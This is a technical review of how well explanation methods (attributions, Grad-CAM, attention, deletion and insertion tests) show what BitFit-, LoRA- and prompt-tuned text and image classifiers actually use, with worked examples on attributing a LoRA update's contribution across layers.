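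Zhou and colleagues tested BitFit on its own only in a small comparison with Vicuna, a generative model based on LLaMA. They trained RoBERTa's bias terms on eight examples, gave Vicuna eight examples in its prompt, and explained 100 test texts from each dataset. Lower faithfulness scores are better.

| Data and model | Plausibility: attention | Plausibility: integrated gradients | Plausibility: Shapley | Faithfulness: attention | Faithfulness: integrated gradients | Faithfulness: Shapley |
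|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, RoBERTa with BitFit | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets, Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI, RoBERTa with BitFit | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI, Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

RoBERTa with BitFit had the better faithfulness scores on tweets and the worse ones on e-SNLI. Since the two models differ in size, pretraining and use of the examples, the table can't isolate the effect of tuning only the biases. The experiment also used the hand-written prompt with both BitFit and full fine-tuning, on the same pretrained models and training sets. Reporting those two variants separately would directly test BitFit against full fine-tuning, though it wouldn't test LoRA.

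### Numerical precision and noisy text

More recent studies of explanation quality also don't establish how the tuning method affects it. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* compares attributions from LoRA, QLoRA and full fine-tuning but doesn't test whether they are faithful.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) provides indirect evidence about QLoRA. In the study, generative models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were prompted to name the important words in e-SNLI examples, first at full precision and then with their weights rounded. Rounding made the answers less faithful on average, and smaller models lost more. QLoRA also starts from rounded weights, but then trains an update that might compensate for the rounding. Fayyaz and colleagues found that such prompted answers were less faithful than the best gradient-based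 scores for their tuned models, so the two kinds of explanation may respond differently to rounding.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested whether the most important word stays the same after typos, deletions and rewording. They scored each word by how much occluding it changed the model's output probabilities. The top word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for larger generative models prompted to classify text. The test measures robustness to altered text rather than faithfulness, and the models differ in both size and design.

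Confidence may explain part of the contrast. BERT and RoBERTa kept the same label for at least 99% of the altered texts on average. If such a classifier gives a probability of 0.999 with or without any one word, the words' scores differ only slightly, and one typo can reorder them. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of confidence by keeping only the texts whose label stayed the same, but this doesn't exclude texts with probabilities near 0.999. Computing the scores from logits would be a better check. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning would also need this check if one method produced more confident classifiers.

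## Whether heat maps of adapted image models mark the evidence used

People often judge a heat map by whether it covers the object or lesion that defines the class. A heat map can pass this plausibility test even if the classifier relies on something else in the image. The most relevant study trained retinal classifiers with LoRA, full fine-tuning and a frozen backbone, but published heat-map scores for only one model. Experiments on a generative chest X-ray model suggest that LoRA can make heat maps look more plausible without showing more accurately what the model uses. With vision transformers, the choice of heat-map method can matter more than the choice between tuned versions of the model.

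### Nine classifiers of retinal disease

Diabetic retinopathy leaves visible lesions on the retina, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (pale deposits). In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained nine classifiers to detect the disease by adapting three vision transformers in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training only a head on a frozen backbone. The transformers were DINOv2, pretrained on unlabelled images; CLIP, pretrained on captioned images; and a third model pretrained on labelled photographs.

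The training and internal test images came from ODIR, a collection of 12,784 image records. The researchers also tested the classifiers on 366 images from APTOS, a separate collection. They applied LoRA at rank 8 to attention matrices only. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC).

| Pretrained model | ODIR: full | ODIR: LoRA | ODIR: frozen | APTOS: full | APTOS: LoRA | APTOS: frozen |
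|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.702 | 0.920 | 0.907 | 0.843 |
| CLIP | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.740 | 0.715 | 0.692 | 0.920 | 0.732 | 0.791 |

The LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 did not differ significantly on either test set, so they would make a good pair for comparing heat maps. The supervised transformer would be a poor choice because its LoRA version did worse than its frozen backbone on APTOS. This LoRA model may be badly trained, since the learning rate for the LoRA matrices was only five times that of full fine-tuning and the paper reports no search over rates. Every run used the same seed, and the significance tests resampled only the test images.

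Verma and colleagues scored how well the heat maps overlapped lesions that experts had outlined in the IDRiD collection. They used 49 images, all showing the disease and all classified correctly by the model. The paper reports these scores for only one DINOv2 model, and none for CLIP or the supervised transformer. The example heat maps come from the LoRA version of DINOv2, but the tuning method is not given in the table of scores. The paper therefore directly compares accuracy across tuning methods, but not heat maps.

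The researchers compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first. If a feature map has activations of 1 and 1 at two positions and gradients of 1 and −1, the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map, while HiResCAM gives 1 and −1.

They then kept the area where the normalised heat map exceeded 0.5 and compared it with the outlined lesions. For a marked area $H$ and a lesion area $M$, the Dice coefficient is

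$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|}.$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The pointing game score is the share of images in which the heat map's highest point falls on a lesion.

| Lesion | Grad-CAM Dice | HiResCAM Dice | Grad-CAM pointing game | HiResCAM pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Haemorrhages | 0.078 | 0.067 | 8.2% | 10.2% |
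| Hard exudates | 0.050 | 0.081 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Soft exudates | 0.024 | 0.037 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| All lesions together | 0.126 | 0.126 | 12.2% | 16.3% |

The pointing-game scores for all lesions together amount to 6 and 8 of the 49 images. The two methods didn't differ significantly on that measure or on Dice.

### What overlap with a lesion measures

As with the overlap scores for chest X-ray heat maps, a low Dice score can result from the size of the areas as well as their position. If lesions cover 5% of an image and the heat map marks 30%, a map that includes every lesion has a Dice score of only 0.29, while a randomly placed area of the same size scores about 0.09. The observed 0.126 would be slightly better than chance in that case, but the paper doesn't report the size of the marked areas or a random control.

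The highest possible Dice score is even lower for small lesions. DINOv2 divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each covering 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 pixels. If a microaneurysm occupies 10 pixels and the heat map marks exactly the patch that contains it, Dice is $20/206$, or about 0.10. The low scores for microaneurysms are therefore partly due to the coarse grid.

The classifier may also have learned to use features other than lesions. ODIR labels each patient rather than each eye, and the researchers applied that label to both eyes. Some training images labelled as diseased could therefore show no visible retinopathy, and training on them would favour other clues. Other eye abnormalities were also listed in 747 patient records with retinopathy. If the classifier does use such clues, a heat map that misses the lesions could still be faithful.

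Lesion overlap can't distinguish a faithful map of a badly trained classifier from an unfaithful map of a good one. Verma and colleagues caution that overlap doesn't establish that a region caused the prediction. Showing that it did requires a test that alters the image.

### Insertion and deletion tests

A deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the ones the heat map ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

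$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{\setminus \text{top } q})\,dq, \qquad \text{Ins} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{\text{top } q})\,dq,$$

where $q$ is the share of pixels removed or added and $c$ is the class. A faithful heat map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

For example, suppose a classifier has learned to associate a camera artefact with diseased eyes. The artefact lies in one quarter of an image and a lesion in another, and the classifier does not use the lesion. Hiding the artefact lowers the predicted probability of disease from 0.9 to 0.1, and hiding any other quarter changes nothing. A heat map that ranks the artefact first has a deletion score of 0.2 and an insertion score of 0.8. A heat map that ranks the lesion first and the artefact last has a deletion score of 0.8 and an insertion score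 of 0.2, even though it matches the lesion perfectly.

Like comprehensiveness for text, deletion and insertion scores depend on the classifier's confidence, but they can shift in opposite directions. If a second classifier relies on the same artefact but its probability falls from only 0.6 to 0.1, the correct ranking has a deletion score of 0.16, which looks better than the first classifier's 0.2, and an insertion score of 0.54, which looks worse than the first classifier's 0.8.

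This could affect a comparison of the two DINOv2 models. Their AUROC on ODIR was almost identical, but before calibration the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.114 for LoRA and 0.177 for full fine-tuning. Scoring a random order of removal would again help detect such an effect.

Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested this on classifiers of wafer maps, which are small grids showing the failed chips on a silicon wafer. When they set removed pixels to zero, attention rollout on a vision transformer scored 0.221 (lower is better), much better than the 0.486 for Grad-CAM on a ResNet, a convolutional network. When they blurred the pixels instead, the scores were 0.693 and 0.559, so the ranking reversed.

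Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise. In a wafer map, zero is a natural replacement for pixels because it already means "no chip here". A retinal photograph has no equivalent value, and a black square in the middle of it is unfamiliar to the classifier. A comparison of tuning methods should therefore use at least two kinds of replacement and check whether the methods rank the same under each.

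### Choosing a heat-map method for a transformer

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose feature maps keep the layout of the image. A vision transformer has a list of vectors instead, one for each patch and usually one for the classification token. To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, an engineer has to choose which vectors or attention weights to treat as feature maps and which gradients to weight them by, then arrange the patch scores into a grid.

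*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified how they adapted the method or explicitly followed an earlier paper that had done so. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

The reviewers describe six places in each layer where Grad-CAM could take its features, and two ways to calculate the weights, from the classification token's gradient or from the average over patches. The standard transformer they tested has 12 layers, which gives 144 maps before counting the ways of combining attention heads. For one photograph of a dog, some maps highlighted the dog, others the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. The phrase "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" therefore does not identify a particular explanation.

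In a standard vision transformer, the head uses only the classification token's final vector. Patch vectors therefore cannot influence the score after the last attention step, and their gradients there are zero. A Grad-CAM map that averages patch gradients from features taken after this step can be nearly blank, even if the classifier relies heavily on the image.

Verma and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the vectors after the last layer's first normalisation, just before its attention step. But those vectors had already passed through attention in every earlier layer, so information about a lesion could have moved to another patch, as the influence of "not" moved to "bad" in the film review. This is another possible reason for the low overlap.

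The tuning methods would also affect this kind of map differently. Two heads on the same frozen backbone can differ only in how they weight its features, while LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change the features.

Jia and colleagues measured how much the choice of heat-map method matters for a single type of model. They trained a small vision transformer from scratch on the wafer maps and calculated deletion scores for several methods. RISE, the last method in the table, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives high scores to the areas that were visible when the class probability was high.

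| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Attention from the last layer | 0.367 |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 |
| RISE | 0.093 |

(The figures for random order and RISE come from one training run. The mean score for rollout varied little across three.)

Grad-CAM was no better than random removal, while rollout did much better. Rollout's lack of class-specific scores may matter little here, since most wafer maps contain at most one type of defect pattern. RISE has an advantage in this test because, like the test, it replaces parts of the image with zeros. It requires 4,000 model runs per image.

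The ranking didn't hold when Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer to detect defects in photographs of manufactured objects. Rollout's maps overlapped the outlined defects better than RISE's, with an intersection over union of 0.244 against 0.116, but their deletion score was worse, at 0.770 against 0.656. Both methods were applied to the same model, so a difference between classifiers can't explain why the more plausible maps had the worse deletion score.

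However, rollout scored higher than RISE on the insertion test, 0.855 against 0.792. Faithfulness scores can therefore conflict with each other as well as with plausibility. The experiment used a single seed, and none of the models used LoRA, so it supports testing several heat-map methods but isn't evidence about tuning.

### LoRA in a generative chest X-ray model

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether heat maps match the effect of hiding parts of an image, before and after LoRA tuning. They used MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter generative model that answers questions about medical images. One tuned version had LoRA on the query, key and value matrices of five middle layers. The other, which they call "Full LoRA", had LoRA on all the projections in all 34 layers. Its pretrained weights stayed frozen, so it is not a fully fine-tuned model, and the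 study doesn't include one.

The tuning was meant to make the model give the same answer when someone rephrased a question. For each X-ray, the researchers hid one of 256 patches at a time and recorded how the margin between the possible answers changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the model's attention to each patch. The table also shows how much of each map fell inside the boxes radiologists drew around the relevant findings. The results cover 474 images.

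| Version and training examples | Correlation (95% interval) | Occlusion effect inside box | Attention inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.098 (−0.121 to −0.075) | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| LoRA on five layers, 500 | −0.050 (−0.071 to −0.030) | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| LoRA on five layers, 12,000 | −0.115 (−0.136 to −0.095) | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| LoRA on all layers, 500 | −0.168 (−0.190 to −0.146) | 18.0% | 9.1% |
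| LoRA on all layers, 12,000 | −0.145 (−0.167 to −0.123) | 16.2% | 8.5% |

All the correlations are slightly negative, so patches that received more attention tended to matter a little less. With 500 examples, the correlation was clearly worse for LoRA on all layers than for LoRA on five layers. With 12,000 examples, which also covered more kinds of task, the two correlations were close and their intervals overlapped. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, so the results don't support a general claim that adapting more layers makes attention less faithful.

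LoRA on all layers made the heat maps look better by another measure, the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the abnormality. On 643 X-rays with detailed outlines of the abnormalities, the score for attention rose from 7.2% in the base model to 21.0% with LoRA on five layers and 42.9% with LoRA on all of them. However, the hiding test on the other X-rays gave no sign that attention had become a better guide to what affected the answer, even though someone who inspected the highest point of each map would probably conclude that tuning had taught the model to use the right part of the image.

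The model may also have relied less on the X-rays. The researchers report that "Full LoRA" gave the same answer without the image in up to 77.9% of cases. A heat map can't explain much about an answer that the question alone determines. An ordinary image classifier receives no question, so it doesn't have this problem, and the result is weak evidence of how LoRA would affect one.

Results again varied more between heat-map methods than between versions of the model. The researchers correlated the heat maps from six methods with the absolute size of the occlusion effect. For integrated gradients, the correlations were −0.276 for the base model, −0.208 for LoRA on five layers and −0.281 for LoRA on all layers. For Winsor-CAM, another gradient-based method, they were −0.059, 0.052 and 0.040. Each method's correlation varied by at most about 0.11 across the three versions, whereas the highest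 and lowest correlations within each version were at least 0.26 apart.

Hiding one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears more than once. If an X-ray shows the same sign of disease in both lungs and either is enough for the answer, hiding one patch changes nothing because the other sign remains. The occlusion map would then give zero to both signs, and an attention map that correctly highlighted them would look unfaithful. Hiding larger areas or pairs of patches would help detect this.

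The correlations also depended on the dataset. On 300 cases from another X-ray collection, they were 0.061 for the base model and for LoRA on five layers, and 0.053 for LoRA on all layers. These values are too close to zero for attention to be a useful explanation, and the change from negative to positive makes it harder to claim that the model systematically attends to the wrong places.

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as controls and report that both passed the localisation tests. The classifiers differed less clearly from the generative models in the insertion and deletion tests. One classifier had an insertion score of 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order, and the largest difference among the generative models was also 0.024. The classifier's result was statistically significant, but it hardly shows that its heat maps are a much better guide.

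### Prompt tuning and selected examples

In *Facing the Elephant in the Room*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with visual prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors at every transformer layer. Prompt tuning was more accurate on 16 of 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Its advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and full fine-tuning often became more accurate.

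Han and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps for both methods on images that the prompt-tuned model classified correctly and the fully fine-tuned model did not. In one image, the prompt-tuned model recognised a bicycle, and its heat map seemed to follow the bicycle's structure. They conclude that prompt tuning guides the model to focus more on important regions.

The choice of images could produce this contrast by itself. Suppose that, with either tuning method, the heat map covers the object in 80% of the images the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Among images that only the prompt-tuned model gets right, its maps will cover the object twice as often as the fully fine-tuned model's, and the reverse will hold among images that only the fully fine-tuned model gets right. If the two models are equally accurate, their maps in this example cover the object equally often overall.

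The two maps may also explain different labels. The caption describes red areas as having a high score for "the class", but doesn't specify whether this is the correct class or the one each model predicted. If it is the predicted class, the fully fine-tuned model's map shows the evidence for a wrong answer, which could well lie away from the bicycle. The examples can illustrate particular mistakes and suggest further tests, but they can't show how often prompt tuning produces better heat maps.

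Prompt tuning can also lead to a coding error. The transformer in this study has 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. If 14 prompt vectors come before the patches and the code removes only the classification token, it will draw the prompts as the top row of the image and shift everything else down one row. The resulting map would still look reasonable.

A better comparison would select images at random and report results separately for those that both models classified correctly, only one did, or neither did. One of the 19 tasks is on diabetic retinopathy, where accuracy averaged over five runs was 73.3% with full fine-tuning and 73.1% with prompt tuning. With accuracy so close, a difference between the heat maps would be much easier to attribute to the tuning method.

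## Measuring what the LoRA update itself contributed

An ordinary heat map or list of word scores explains a whole classifier without separating what tuning added from what the backbone learned in pretraining. With LoRA, engineers can study what tuning added because they can keep the update apart from the pretrained weights and turn it down or off. A 2026 method for text classifiers scores words by how far LoRA moves their internal vectors, but a large movement doesn't guarantee that a word matters to the decision. The studies that remove LoRA updates from parts of a network concern generative models.

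### Turning the update down

After training, keep the head as it is and give every adapted matrix the weights

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \lambda\,sBA,$$

where $s = \alpha/r$ as before. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the trained classifier, and at $\lambda = 0$ the update is gone. The same procedure works for full fine-tuning if the engineer has saved the pretrained weights, with the total change $W - W_0$ in place of $sBA$.

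The simplest way to compare the classifier with and without the LoRA update is to subtract one attribution from the other. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) does this for successive versions of classical classifiers such as support vector machines. For gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, the result is exactly the attribution of the difference between the two scores. That isn't true of Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, or of attention rollout, which doesn't use the score.

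In the one-layer example, LoRA changes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.3). For the input (1, 1), the ordinary attribution gives the second feature a positive score of 0.3. But subtracting the base model's attribution from the tuned model's gives (0.4, −0.2), so tuning made the classifier rely on that feature less.

Testing intermediate values of $\lambda$ can show when an attribution changes. In the earlier example, where the score is the larger of two hidden values, neither the score nor the gradient changes until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.56, when all the credit moves from the first feature to the second. The full update raises the score by only 8%, so researchers need to measure changes in both the attribution and the output.

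The $\lambda = 0$ model combines the pretrained backbone with a head trained on vectors that the update had altered, so it is not equivalent to a classifier trained on a frozen backbone. Suppose the pretrained backbone represents a positive review as (1, 0) and the update changes this to (1, 1). A head with weights (0.2, 1) scores the review 1.2 with the update and 0.2 without it, so the update appears to supply five-sixths of the score. But a head trained on the frozen backbone could have learned the weights (1.2, 0) and scored the review 1.2 without the update.

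Training such a head and reporting its accuracy beside that of the $\lambda = 0$ model would show how much of the apparent contribution comes from this mismatch. A classifier that scores label words with a frozen output layer avoids the problem, because at $\lambda = 0$ it is the pretrained model (with rounded weights in the case of QLoRA).

### Dividing the change among layers

To find out which layers' updates changed the output, give each adapted layer $\ell$ its own scale $\lambda_\ell$ and let $F(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L)$ be the score for one input. Now raise all the scales together, so that each equals $t$, from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

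$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_\ell}(t, \dots, t).$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$F(1, \dots, 1) - F(0, \dots, 0) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} C_\ell, \qquad C_\ell = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_\ell}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

These are integrated gradients with the layer scales as the inputs and zero as the baseline, so the contributions $C_\ell$ add up to the total change. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all layers, so approximating the integral with 20 values of $t$ takes 20 passes, however many layers there are.

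Several papers integrate gradients over something other than the input. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) integrates along a straight line between two sets of weights in an image-restoration model, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does so while raising the masks on a language model's components together from 0 to 1. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) integrates the gradient of the training loss from a zero update to the current one, but uses the result to choose each layer's rank, not to explain decisions.

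The integral differs from removing one layer's update at a time whenever the updates interact. Suppose a classifier has two adapted layers and

$$F = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

The score is 0 without either update and 3 with both, so the total change is 3. The derivative with respect to $\lambda_1$ is $1 + \lambda_2$, which equals $1 + t$ along the path. Its integral is 1.5, so the first layer gets 1.5. By symmetry, the second layer also gets 1.5. Removing either update alone lowers the score from 3 to 1, a drop of 2.

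| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding one update alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drop from removing one update alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integral | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The discrepancy comes from the product $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which adds 1 only when both updates are present. This term could arise if the first layer's update writes a signal that the second layer's update amplifies. Removing either update eliminates this joint effect, so summing the two drops counts it twice. Adding one update alone does not produce it, and the integral assigns half of it to each layer.

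Interaction can also hide a contribution. If $F = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 - \lambda_1\lambda_2$, either update alone raises the score to 1. Removing only one therefore leaves the score unchanged, which might suggest that neither matters, but the integral gives each layer 0.5.

Splitting a joint effect equally is a convention, and the integral doesn't always do so. For $F = \lambda_1\lambda_2^2$, it gives the first layer 1/3 and the second 2/3, although removing either one eliminates the effect. Shapley values, which use only models with each update fully on or off, would give both layers 1/2. The difference comes from the classifier's behaviour at partial scales, where nobody trained it or intends to use it. *ExPLAIND* (2025) instead adds up each layer's influence over the actual training steps. This records how the model reached its final weights, but requires information from throughout training.

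### Scoring words by how far LoRA moves them

Rafiuddin (2026), in *MaskLoRA*, uses the update to score individual tokens in BERT and RoBERTa, so this evidence does concern LoRA in classifiers. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the score is the length of the change in its vector when LoRA is switched on:

$$s_{i,\ell} = \lVert h_{i,\ell}(\lambda = 1) - h_{i,\ell}(\lambda = 0) \rVert.$$

The method divides this by the layer's average and then combines the layers. Its main purpose is to save computation by dropping low-scoring tokens. The model learns which tokens to drop, and the training objective rewards it for producing the same output without them.

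The table gives the results when each method keeps half the tokens, averaged over three sentence-classification tasks and one question-answering task. Sufficiency is performance on the kept tokens as a share of performance on the full text. Necessity is the share of answers that fail or change when the kept tokens are removed. The last column shows how much the output probabilities change when the model is given only the kept tokens.

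| Method | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Necessity (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskLoRA | 99.2% | 59.3% | 0.071 |
| MaskLoRA, dropping learned only after training | 98.7% | 54.1% | 0.090 |
| MaskLoRA, no reward for matching outputs | 98.9% | 52.0% | 0.140 |
| Learned dropping without LoRA scores | 98.8% | 49.7% | 0.095 |
| Attention | 98.5% | 42.3% | 0.113 |
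| Gradient | 98.1% | 36.9% | 0.118 |

The necessity results are encouraging, particularly for the version that starts dropping tokens only after training, which is closest to an ordinary LoRA classifier. The sufficiency results are less informative because every method kept at least 98% of the full performance and the comparison doesn't include random selection. Some of the advantage comes from the training objective. Without the reward for matching outputs, the divergence was worse than for attention or gradients.

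A mathematical bound seems to offer stronger support. If $S$ is the set of kept tokens and $\hat{s}_i$ is a token's combined score, Rafiuddin proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le C \sum_{i \notin S} \hat{s}_i,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the output probabilities with the full and reduced text, KL is the divergence in the table and $C$ is a constant. Dropping tokens with small scores should therefore change the output little. But the proof assumes that a token's effect on the logits is at most a constant times its shift, which is most of what the bound is supposed to establish.

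That assumption can easily fail, because the size of a word's shift doesn't determine how much the word affects the score. Suppose a classifier's head adds up the first entry of every token's final vector. If LoRA moves "funny" from (1, 0) to (1, 5), the shift has a length of 5 but the score doesn't change. If LoRA leaves "terrible" at (−3, 0), the shift is zero, yet deleting the word raises the score by 3.

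Taking the dot product of the shift and the gradient of the score would solve the first problem. For "funny" this gives $(1, 0) \cdot (0, 5) = 0$, as it should. "Terrible" also gets zero, which correctly measures what LoRA changed but not how much the word matters.

The shifts may be more informative in real classifiers than in this example. Rafiuddin found a correlation of 0.68 between the shifts and the sensitivity of the logits in layers 6 to 8. This is substantial, but it accounts for only about 46% of the variance, and Rafiuddin writes that the scores are "not causal ground truth". As with Grad-CAM, a large shift at "bad" in a later layer could also be a response to "not".

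The definition of the scores requires running the model with and without LoRA, because shifts in early layers carry over into later ones. To save time, however, the paper describes computing the scores from each layer's LoRA branch alone, which can give different results from the second adapted layer onwards.

### Removing updates from generative models

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) provide a real case of the interaction in the two-layer example in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They tuned a 32-billion-parameter generative model on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, adding a rank-1 update to every attention and feed-forward matrix. These updates achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning produced on three tests of mathematics and science.

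The researchers first removed the updates from one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. Of the 64 layers, layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. They then removed either all the attention updates or all the feed-forward updates. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the sums calculated before rounding.

| Test | Gain from all updates | Drop without attention updates | Drop without feed-forward updates | Sum of drops |
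|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 14.1 |

On MATH500, the two drops add up to the total gain. On the other tests their sum exceeds it, as 2 plus 2 exceeded 3. On AIME, the model without feed-forward updates scored 13.3%, below the untuned model's 23.3%. Its attention updates had been trained alongside the feed-forward updates that were removed, much as the head in the $\lambda = 0$ classifier had been trained on different vectors.

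Ward and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward updates drive most of the improvement. Each group's Shapley value is the average of the gain from adding it to the untuned model and the loss from removing it from the tuned one, and these values add up to the total gain. On AIME, the feed-forward updates account for 25.0 points and the attention updates for 1.7. On MATH500, the values are 6.6 and 1.0. On GPQA-Diamond, they are 5.1 and 4.0, so the conclusion is much weaker there.

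Accuracy may exaggerate the interaction. If solving a problem takes 1.5 units of improvement and each group of updates supplies 1, the model fails the problem when either group is removed, even though their contributions simply add. The AIME results are also coarse, because all the scores are multiples of 1/30. If the test had 30 problems, the gain was 8 problems and the drops were 4 and 11.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) studied a 0.5-billion-parameter generative model with LoRA on the query, key and value matrices. It used path patching, which changes the output of one part of the network and measures how the prediction responds. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6%, although the feed-forward blocks had no LoRA updates. Zuo and colleagues explain that the feed-forward blocks process the altered output of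 the attention blocks.

But changing a whole block's output also disturbs the work it learned to do in pretraining. A separate experiment comes closer to isolating LoRA. The researchers recorded each block's output with LoRA switched off and inserted it into a run with LoRA on. The feed-forward share was then between 62.4% and 63.8% on three datasets. The model without LoRA had shares of 56.2% to 60.0%, so most of the feed-forward blocks' lead probably existed before tuning. (Those reference figures must come from another kind of intervention, since inserting a model's own outputs back into it changes nothing. The gap of 3.8 to 6.3 points is therefore not a clean measure of LoRA's effect.)

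The same concern applies to the ranking of layers. The seven most important layers for each of four datasets had an average Jaccard similarity of 39.5%, which the researchers take as evidence that LoRA's important layers depend on the task. However, the ranking of layers after tuning correlated with the ranking in the untuned model at 0.63 in the original LoRA configuration and at up to 0.89 in others. Some differences between tasks may therefore reflect which layers the pretrained model already used for each kind of text.

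The researchers removed the LoRA updates themselves from the query, key and value matrices, one matrix type at a time. The value updates accounted for about 46% of the combined effect, and the query and key updates for about 27% each. These shares alone don't show whether the updates interact. If removing either of two updates causes a drop of 2, each gets a 50% share, whether removing both together causes a drop of 3 or 4.

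### Explaining the change or the classifier

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an update changes a model's behaviour, explanations should target the change itself. A conventional explanation addresses why a model gives a particular output, but may not identify what the update altered. They also argue that behavioural tests are not enough, because a test can detect a harmful change without showing how to fix it or anticipate the next one.

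One proposal is to explain the original and fine-tuned models under matched conditions and compare the explanations. In its example, a small generative model was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. When integrated gradients were computed for the same response in both versions, words such as "mild" and "headache" had more influence in the tuned one. The two versions' internal vectors differed most in the third-to-last layer. Replacing the tuned model's vectors there with the original ones made its answers more like the original model's, which is stronger evidence of the update's effect than the attributions alone.

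Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls to separate the change being studied from the general effects of further training. For the medical example, this could mean fine-tuning another copy of the model on harmless advice of the same length and style. If "mild" gained as much influence in that copy, its higher score wouldn't explain the harmful answers.

Even a perfect explanation of the change leaves out what the base model already did. Suppose the $\lambda = 0$ classifier for "Funny, not bad" is the crude one, $f = 3nb - 2b$, and LoRA adds a response to "funny", giving $f = u + 3nb - 2b$ and raising the score from 1 to 2.

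| Integrated gradients | funny | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update off | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Update on | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The difference correctly shows that LoRA added only the response to "funny". But an engineer who looked only at the difference would miss that the label depends on "not". Deleting "not" lowers the score to −1 and reverses the label, while deleting "funny" leaves the score at 1 and the label positive.

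The omission is more serious when the base model has learned something harmful. If pretraining led it to treat the name of a nationality as a sign of a negative review, and LoRA leaves that response unchanged, the name's score in the difference is zero. An audit of the update would find nothing wrong, although the tuned classifier would still score reviews that mention the name as more negative. Both the $\lambda = 0$ attribution and an ordinary attribution of the tuned classifier would reveal the problem.
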